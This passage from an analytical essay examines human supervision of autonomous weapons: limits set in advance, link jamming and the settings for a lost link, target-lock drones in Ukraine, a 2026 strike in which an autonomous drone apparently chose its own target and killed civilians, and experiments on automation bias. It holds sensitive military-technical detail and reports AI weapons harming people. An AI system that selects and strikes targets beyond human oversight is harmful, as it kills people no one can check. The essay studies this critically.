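He also thinks that setting limits can involve more human judgment than giving approval. Someone who sets limits has to consider the whole engagement in advance, whereas someone who receives a computer's recommendations may just defer to them. This is a fair reason not to assume that a weapon with a human in the loop must be safer.

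But Wood's argument is about control and responsibility, and a weapon under control in his sense can still do a great deal of harm. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally. Wood would still consider the anti-tank weapon under control if it destroyed a bulldozer despite the commander's precautions, and he does not estimate how often that would happen. He also assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand their weapons, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He adds that he is not necessarily recommending unsupervised weapons.

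The law of war does not demand any specific amount of live supervision either. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of his 2022 article, Tim McFarland infers a minimum from existing legal duties. People who plan or conduct an attack must take precautions to spare civilians, so they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change the weapon's behaviour to do so. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but states often tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches.

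McFarland therefore suggests treating the requirement as risk management, in which the people responsible watch for developments that would make a violation too likely and respond to them. On that reasoning, a weapon might need no live intervention if very little can change between launch and impact, but if a lot can change, limits set beforehand are not enough, because someone has to notice the change and act on it. He also names runaway failure, where no person can intervene, as a risk particular to autonomous weapons.

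In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes two layers of certification instead of requiring human control over each attack. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, the weapon's makers and buyers must prove through rigorous testing that it performs better than people would in similar circumstances. She doubts that last-minute human control is worth much, because people under time pressure overlook evidence. In 1994, for instance, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after misidentifying them as Iraqi, killing all 26 people on board.

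Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against buildings and bridges, because it navigates with digital maps and does not use machine learning. The Department of Defense would call it semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the target. But Cummings says only a small percentage of targets are fixed and well mapped. For targets that move or appear without warning, she wanted people to stay in control until a weapon had been proven. Her argument therefore supports relying on limits alone mainly where a person has already chosen the target.

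### When the forecast is wrong

A commander who launches the anti-tank weapon at night is assuming that farmers are asleep, but they may be harvesting late or moving machinery away from the fighting. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), written for a group of academics who campaign on robot arms control, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini consider it too permissive to limit human control to the planning stage. Control at that stage helps little with targets of opportunity, which planners have not examined beforehand, and they call relying on it deeply problematic when civilians are around.

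Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a veto for weapons like Phalanx that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. They would reject any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement after launch, which seems to rule out the Harpy. They treat loitering and learned decision-making as reasons to require more control, because both can make a weapon less predictable. They also want someone to be accountable and a moral agent to make decisions about life and death, and those demands would apply even if a Harpy never hit a wrong target.

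A limit can also be wrong from the start. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error. Cummings uses the case to show that accountability for a human choice of target is clear. The case also shows that even the tightest area limit, a single point on a map, prevents no harm if the point is wrong.

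People sometimes attack outside their assigned area. In January 1991 the pilots of two A-10 aircraft were operating in a "kill box" just inside Kuwait, an area where they could attack any suitable target. They strafed a Marine convoy two kilometres inside Saudi Arabia, in clear weather at noon, and lightly injured two people, according to GulfLINK. A machine with working satellite navigation would probably stay inside its area more reliably, but an enemy who can deceive its navigation can cause it to attack outside that area.

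How well a limit on target type works depends on how precisely the target can be described. A radar signal has a few measurable features, such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses, so engineers can specify which values count as a match and check which other transmitters come close. They cannot specify a tank in the same way for software that learned to recognize tanks from thousands of pictures. Cummings describes an image-recognition system that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they lay in unusual positions, as vehicles on a battlefield often do.

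Her evidence is from 2019, and image recognition has improved since then. But she also raised a problem for testing, that engineers could not predict which images would cause a mistake. A lower error rate does not by itself fix this. If a commander restricts such a weapon to tanks, it can still attack whatever its software classifies as a tank, and nobody can list all of those things beforehand.

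Wood's remedy is to combine sensors, which works as long as they make different mistakes. If three sensors each mistook 10% of bulldozers for tanks, independently of one another, all three would mistake only one bulldozer in a thousand. But bulldozers, like tanks, are large, loud and heavy, so the radar, sound and vibration sensors in his example are all likely to mistake the same bulldozer for a tank. Adding a camera would therefore help much more than adding another microphone.

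### Open sea and towns

Limits work best at sea, especially underwater. Ships are far apart, most move slowly, and naval staffs often know roughly which ones are in an area. If a munition with a single warhead spends 20 minutes over a stretch of ocean and can react only to enemy warships' radars, there will rarely be anything else for it to hit. How well limits work depends as much on the signature the weapon responds to as on its being used at sea. A missile that recognizes ships by their shape or radar echo is riskier in a busy shipping lane. Nearby friendly ships also matter, and the *Missouri* was hit at sea because one was close by.

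A town is worse in almost every respect. Suppose the anti-tank weapon, which attacks 5% of the look-alikes it meets, has to pass 50 lorries, buses and diggers before it finds a tank. The chance that it attacks at least one of them first is about 92%. Its error rate would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5,000 to bring that chance below 1%. Shrinking the search area helps less than it would in the countryside, because even a small part of a town contains many vehicles, and an hour later it contains different ones.

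Civilians in a town are also close to lawful targets. A weapon that never misidentified a vehicle could still kill a family walking past a tank, and no restriction on target type would protect them. A smaller warhead would reduce the danger, as would a shorter time between a person's last look at the street and the impact. Weapons that target people are even harder to limit in advance, because soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets but look much the same to a sensor.

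Commanders could set limits tight enough to use the weapon even in a town, such as one street, five minutes and one shot, just after somebody has checked who is there. But they would then have nearly chosen the target themselves, and the weapon would offer little that an ordinary guided missile does not. If they want it to search among civilians for an hour, someone needs to be able to see what it has found and stop it from attacking.

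## Weapons that lose or lack a link to their supervisor

A supervisor needs a working link to see what a weapon has found and to tell it to stop. For most drones this is a radio link, which carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. An enemy can cut one of these signals and leave the other, so an operator might watch a drone close in on the wrong vehicle and be unable to stop it.

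### Why links fail near the target

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with noise on the same frequency. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a small jammer near the drone can overpower a strong transmitter far away. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 400 times as strongly as the commands. Armies put jammers beside what they want to protect, so the link often fails in the last part of the flight, when a supervisor most needs it. Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

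Terrain and distance can cut the link even without enemy interference. Video links usually use radio frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, woods and buildings block them. Even over flat ground, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal beyond about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is at 2 metres, the limit is about 47 kilometres for a drone flying at 100 metres, but only about 15 kilometres once the drone descends to 5 metres to attack.

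A steep dive can also weaken the link, because many simple antennas work well to the sides but poorly along their own length. An upright antenna on a drone in level flight is weakest toward the sky and the ground. When the drone noses over, one of these weak directions swings toward the horizon behind it, where the operator often is.

Armies can either maintain the link or use weapons that work without one. Hindustan Times reports that Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The cable allows supervision until impact, but the drone has to carry the spool and the cable can snag. In 2025, Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals.

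### What the weapon does next

Designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon does when its link drops. There are four main settings.

| Setting | Effect on harm | Effect on military value |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | No attack goes ahead without a person, but the drone and its warhead still come down somewhere | An enemy with a jammer can defeat the weapon |
| Return | As with aborting, but the warhead leaves the area if the drone can still navigate | The army keeps the drone but loses the attack |
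| Continue to the chosen target | A person has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack | Jamming in the last seconds no longer helps the enemy |
| Search for a new target | Nobody checks what the software chooses | The weapon works even if it never had a link |

The earlier estimate for a weapon with a human in the loop assumed that the weapon holds fire when the link is down, which is true only of the first two settings. With the last setting, an enemy who jams the link leaves the weapon able to fire without supervision.

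In an invented example, operators choose targets for 100 drones, and jamming cuts the links to 60 of them in the last seconds. If those 60 abort, only 40 attacks go ahead instead of 100. If they continue, and in 2% of attacks something changes at the end that would have made an operator call the drone off, about one of the 60 makes an attack that its operator would have stopped. If the 60 search for new targets instead, and the software chooses wrongly 10% of the time, they make six wrong attacks. Continuing to the chosen target therefore recovers most of the military value for a fairly small increase in harm, at least on an empty road. On a busy street, such changes could affect far more than 2% of attacks.

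Under the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive, an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

Some engineers would go further and let a drone search for its target alone once an operator has guided it to the area, as one expert describes in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The same expert warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could make it a danger to friendly forces or civilians. Whoever launches such a drone can rely only on the limits on area and target type.

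### Final-approach guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI guidance on Ukrainian and Russian drones belongs to the third setting. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a target, marks it on the screen and presses a button. According to *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, the Russian trade site VPK.name's summary of a report by the British outlet Forces News, the onboard computer then stores the object's outline, colour and texture. It compares each new camera frame with that pattern and steers to keep the object in the centre of the picture, even if the object moves. When jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack, whereas an ordinary drone would stop working or fly to a preset point.

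Soldiers use the term last-mile autonomy for weapons that keep a person in the loop only until they lock onto a target. Ukraine's defence ministry tested such drones in September 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Each had to find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, so if the link fails just after a lock at that distance, the attack relies on a human judgment that is 18 seconds old at impact.

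An operator who chooses the target can prevent two kinds of error. They can reject an object of the wrong kind, such as a bulldozer that software might mistake for a tank. They can also reject an object of the right kind in the wrong circumstances, such as a military lorry parked outside a school. Software that only compares shapes would not take the school into account.

This works only if the operator can make out the target. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, an article by Мартищенко for Radio Svoboda, opens with a quote from someone who says approvingly that you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. An operator who locks on to the square without recognizing what is inside it does very little to screen out wrong targets.

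Other errors arise after the drone locks onto a target. A bus may pull up beside the target, or the crew may climb out with their hands raised. The lock may shift to a similar vehicle when the target passes behind trees. The drone may also hit something on the way. A live operator could sometimes correct any of these errors, though avoiding a collision depends more on steering than on judgment.

Software that tries to find a lost target again can also end up selecting one that no person chose. Another expert UNN quotes says AI can pick out the object that most closely matches a stored image and head toward it. But some object is always the closest match, so the designer has to set a minimum level of similarity below which the drone doesn't attack. If that minimum is too low, a drone that has lost the car its operator chose will attack a different one.

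Manufacturers sometimes describe these weapons as being under human control. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point, told UNN that her company's systems can recognize a target and make the final approach during a prolonged loss of communication, but that a human still has to be in the loop. During such a loss, that human can only be someone who made the decision earlier.

### Use and success figures

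Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reports. The ministry has an interest in showing progress, and the claim includes no starting number. The increase also doesn't show that accuracy improved, since ten times as many drones with the same success rate would produce the same result. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems against targets, according to РБК-Україна's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* (October 2026). An arms makers' association told the outlet that in most combat systems a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire.

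The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a target-lock module for other makers' drones at $150 and up. According to Hindustan Times, the company claims that a drone with the module hits its target two to five times as often and costs 10% to 20% more. If that is right, the cost per hit falls by 40% to 78%, which would explain the demand. But the range is wide, and the company is advertising its own product. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. That figure is a best case.

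None of these figures measures hits on the wrong target. Better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the target its operator chose, even if that choice was wrong. Suppose operators launch 100 drones and choose the wrong target for five of them. If the hit rate rises from 20% to 60%, the drones hit 57 right targets instead of 19, but also three wrong ones instead of one. The number of drones that miss falls from 80 to 40, which matters to people who live near the target.

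### Drones that never had a link

A drone with no control link has no link to jam, and it does not give away its operator's position. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both tried such drones. Drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*, as UNITED24 Media reports, that in about 2024 a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection and no video, to attack whatever they detected. He said that other drones later flown over the area showed the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The unit could learn what its weapons had done only afterwards, when it was too late for a supervisor to intervene. UNITED24 Media says Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the episode, and that current Ukrainian defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation.

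Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine spent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, he told *The Times* that the system attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Outsiders would find his account hard to check in Russian-held territory.

Russia's main airframe is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of plywood, aluminium tube and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive for 30 to 60 kilometres, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported an attack by a Molniya without a control antenna. He then said that Russia was using an autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia,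 a city close to the front, and that drone detectors no longer protected people from it. Detectors that rely on radio signals cannot pick up a drone that sends none, so removing the link can also remove the victims' warning.

General Cherry, a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones, described use on a smaller scale. According to Інтерфакс-Україна's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія"*, the company said the Russians were launching up to ten AI-equipped Molniyas on average at various times of day, and that Ukrainian forces had first shot some down in late June using its products.

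### The strike of 6 July 2026

Russian drones began attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia on the morning of 6 July, the head of the regional administration, Ivan Fedorov, said in Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. The New York Times published an investigation of one of these attacks on 24 August, and other outlets retold it in detail.

Russian operators launched about six small drones toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. Near the station, the software in one drone picked its final target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognize. The drone missed, struck the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy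 Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. This account comes from Hindustan Times, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, adds that the drone had failed to get around a building near the station.

The first official account gave a different location for the strike. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported that evening that two people were dead and nine hurt, including an eight-year-old boy. Ivan Fedorov said the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. An explosion against a wall next to the station could also have damaged the cars, so the accounts may describe the same event.

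### What investigators know and what they infer

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone strike killed three civilians | Names and ages, and official reports from the same day | Established |
| Russia put Nvidia computers in drones that it sent to the city | Reporters photographed the module in two drones, and Nvidia recognized its product | Established for those two drones |
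| The fatal drone had no link to an operator | Ukrainian officials and experts report no antennas and no radio signals | One side's account, with physical evidence |
| The software could select targets | Ukrainian specialists say they read its code | One side's account |
| The fatal drone chose the propane tanks | The code, the missing antennas and the flight toward the station | Inferred |
| The drone hit the wall while trying to reach the tanks | The position of the building | Inferred |

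According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two unexploded drones, but the investigation does not show the remains of the drone that killed three people. This is the weakest point in its evidence. Meduza also says that the module experts read came from "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the fatal drone or another from the same campaign. The two intact drones had the same kind of equipment, so the fatal one probably worked the same way, but this does not prove it.

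*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without antennas could simply be following a preset route, so missing antennas alone don't show that it selects its own targets. The code is better evidence of autonomous targeting because it reportedly showed which kinds of object the software was to recognize and attack. Investigators could read it only because the Russians had not encrypted the module, and the Russians could easily encrypt the next one.

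Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she added the condition that the findings about the attack are correct.

People also made more of the decision than "the drone chose its target" suggests. They selected the petrol station, or at least the small area around it, and somebody had trained the software to detect propane tanks. The software selected the exact object and the moment to strike, which is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon. But if the station had only one group of tanks, the operators knew fairly precisely what they were sending it to hit.

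### What a live supervisor would have changed

With no link, nobody could have stopped the attack after launch, so the catch rate for live supervision was zero. Even with a link, the three people might not have been saved.

A supervisor stops an attack only after judging it to be wrong. These operators had sent the drones to a petrol station, and officials in Zaporizhzhia cited by Rzeczpospolita say that Russia was targeting fuel sites as well as military ones. If the software recognized propane tanks and turned toward them, it was doing what its owners wanted, and an operator watching the video would probably have let the attack continue. УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* reports that within days another drone set a petrol station in the city on fire and killed at least one person, but does not say how that drone found its target.

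The operators apparently did not intend the drone to crash into the block of flats. A pilot with clear video might have seen the building in time to steer around it. But the pilot would have been flying the drone rather than supervising it, and would have needed a good link to a drone flying low among buildings, 14 kilometres beyond the front, in a country that jams heavily. If the link had dropped and final-approach guidance had taken over, the drone might still have hit the building.

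Better steering might not have meant fewer deaths either. A pilot who got around the building would have reached the propane tanks, with drivers and staff nearby. A stop command in the last seconds might not have helped much. Unless it also disarmed the warhead, the drone would still have fallen somewhere in the same neighbourhood with up to 5 kilograms of live explosive.

An operator who cared about the people below could have turned the drone away much earlier, but only with a working link. Human crews do not always turn drones away. In July 2025 a Molniya hit the courtyard of a house in the village of Pravdyne in Kherson region, killing a one-year-old boy and injuring his grandmother. Ukraine's General Staff attributed the attack to a Russian drone crew, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone unit after Kherson infant killed*. It is not known whether the crew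 could see who was in the courtyard.

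## Whether the supervisor notices that the weapon is wrong

A supervisor with clear video and a working stop command still has to realize that an attack is wrong. In the catch-rate formula, *n* is the probability that the supervisor realizes this when the link works. The supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the weapon's own classification, must be paying attention when it appears, and must be willing to overrule a machine that is usually right.

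### Evidence from outside the weapon

Suppose an anti-tank weapon labels 1,000 objects as tanks, and 20 of them are bulldozers. Its supervisor sees only an identical map symbol marked "tank" for each object, so they cannot tell which 20 are wrong. Rejecting one attack in ten at random would spare about two bulldozers and 98 tanks. Even a rested and conscientious supervisor will, on average, block the same share of wrong attacks as of right ones.

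A confidence score beside the label would help only if the score is lower when the label is wrong. Video from the weapon's camera is more useful, because a person may recognize a bulldozer's blade that the software missed, though fog or a good decoy can fool both. Evidence from another source is better still, such as a second drone, a map of building sites or a radio call from friendly troops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". The paper is about programs that carry out office and coding tasks by themselves, but the same requirement applies to weapons.

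Even with good evidence, a supervisor can be unsure whether a weapon has identified its target correctly. Suppose the weapon labels 1,000 objects as tanks, but 20 are bulldozers. On video, 90% of the bulldozers look like bulldozers to the supervisor, but so do 5% of the tanks, because of dust or distance. Of the 67 objects that look like bulldozers, 18 are bulldozers and 49, or 73%, are tanks. Stopping all 67 attacks makes sense only if hitting a bulldozer is more than 2.7 times as bad as letting a tank go. If a better weapon mislabelled only two objects in 1,000, hitting a bulldozer would have to be about 28 times as bad. Deferring to an accurate weapon can therefore be sensible. As a weapon improves, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of its errors, although there are fewer of them to catch.

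### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed signals they should have seen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours. They had to report the occasional step of double length, which occurred 12 times every half hour. In his 1948 results, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. The signal was easy to see and no machine was giving advice, so detection declined because of the watching itself. Most of the decline came early, so a supervisor may become less reliable long before the end of a shift.

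Wrong attacks by a weapon good enough to field will also be rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing and give up each search sooner. The example above, where one "tank" in 50 is a bulldozer, falls between the last two conditions.

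Supervisors of automated systems often have other work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault. People caught 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults. A supervisor with one screen and no other duties may therefore do much better than one who is also talking on the radio and planning the next mission.

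### Automation bias

Even an alert supervisor can see evidence that the machine is wrong and still follow its advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, usually but not always correctly. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events, while students with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid 65% of the time.

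A supervisor on the loop makes what psychologists call an error of omission when they fail to step in because no alarm sounds. A supervisor who has to approve each attack makes an error of commission when they approve a wrong target.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, used this research to rank five levels of human supervision:

| Level | What the person does |
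|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting each attack |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the software provides |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that the software selected |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack that the software selected |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack |

Sharkey accepts level 1, and would accept level 2, if the person understands the situation around the target, is mentally engaged, and has enough time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack. He rejects level 3, a strict form of human in the loop, because of automation bias. He also rejects level 4, which is human on the loop, because a short time to veto would make that bias worse.

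His ranking implies that *n* falls as the software takes over more of the choice. This is plausible, but most of the experiments closest to weapons test only level 3, where a person decides whether to accept a single recommendation, so they cannot show how much better people would do at level 2 or how much worse at level 4.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran the largest of these studies, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

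In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

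This result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends without question. But it does not give a value for *n*, because the researchers compared how willing people were to approve strikes from two sources, not how well they told wrong targets from right ones.

Psychologists measure how well someone can tell right attacks from wrong ones separately from how readily they stop attacks. In their standard model, someone who catches 60% of wrong attacks and stops 5% of right ones could catch 90% just by becoming more suspicious, but would then also stop about 27% of right attacks. With 980 right attacks, that means blocking about 260 instead of 49. Only better evidence or better judgment can help them catch more wrong attacks without stopping more right ones. The detailed information that removed the aversion in the Israeli study may likewise have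 helped participants judge the targets, or it may simply have reassured them.

A person's willingness to stop a strike may also depend on how they feel about the people it would hit. According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in the comments below Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) came closer to measuring *n*, because the researchers gave people advice they knew to be wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. A cadet gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The advice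 was as likely to be wrong as right. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where the picture held enough detail to determine the right answer. According to their statistical model, when the AI's advice was wrong, a cadet had an 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer and a civilian had an 18.2% chance. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

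The 8.3% figure counts only cadets who changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it does not mean that cadets caught 92% of the AI's errors. It leaves out those whose first answer was already wrong and was then confirmed by the AI. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, 23% started out wrong, another 8% followed the AI into error, and about 69% finished with the right answer. The same rough calculation gives about 34% for the civilians, who got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. On these figures, the cadets did better mostly because they were better at recognizing the aircraft, and only partly because they resisted the AI.

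Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds, which would mean that they were far more averse to the AI than biased toward it. That figure is doubtful because it probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

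Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the source of the advice had been tested extensively, whereas this made almost no difference to the civilians. An army would want this sensitivity to testing, but even a well-tested weapon sometimes makes mistakes. The cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians, but we cannot tell from the study whether that knowledge, their military training or the three years between the surveys explains the difference.

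None of the cadets was a trained air-defence operator. The course director asked 529 cadets to take part, and 236 volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The survey took only about 12 minutes and half of the AI's advice was wrong, so the cadets had no chance to get used to a reliable machine. The study also could not measure errors of omission, because the cadets always answered before the AI did.

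Two other studies examined moral choices in military settings. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They made decisions without an AI, with an AI that favored attacking, and with one that favored caution. The advice influenced their decisions in the hard cases, and they felt less responsible when either AI was involved. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical problems from either a robot or a human. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

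The two results are compatible, because people are not always aware of what has influenced them. Soldiers may also distrust a machine's assessment of whether a strike is justified but trust its identification of the target. If so, they would be more likely to stop a strike on a correctly identified target near a school than a strike on a bulldozer labelled as a tank.

### Experiments with other people

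Missy Cummings tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a Navy cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Automating more of the retargeting did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias. She concluded that designers should identify where automation does not belong as well as where it does. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats the layout of such aids as an ethical matter because it affects who is accountable for the decision. Her mock-up was too crude to show how often a trained missile controller would miss a wrong recommendation, but few other experiments have used a task so close to real weapons control.

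Kahn and colleagues took their civilian comparison group from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how people's knowledge and experience of AI affect their reliance on its advice, so they gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

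People with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. If this also holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make supervisors worse before more training makes them better. But the survey included few experts, since only 25 of its 9,000 respondents answered its questions about AI correctly. It also compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for junior military personnel on a task like this, but the cadets' results three years later suggest otherwise.

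The most discouraging figures come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

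| | In a laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they still usually changed their answers when it disagreed with them. How human it looked made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 65% of disagreements even with a plain machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Online participants rated the robots as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. They may have had good reason to doubt themselves, since their confidence in their first answers averaged only 56%. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident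 in them than those who switched.

But the participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against. The symbol was gone, the image without it looked the same whatever the right answer was, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right. They were in nearly the same position as the supervisor who sees only the word "tank", except that they also had a shaky memory of the answer. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Their results are a warning about supervisors without independent evidence, and should not be applied to a trained operator who can zoom in.

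Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that a supervisor may resist a wrong attack more than a wrong order to hold fire.

Experts can also fail to correct a machine's errors, even with the evidence in front of them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. These were professionals doing their own job, so they are better stand-ins for a trained weapon crew than students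 are. However, reading a mammogram is different from identifying an aircraft, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### What helps people notice

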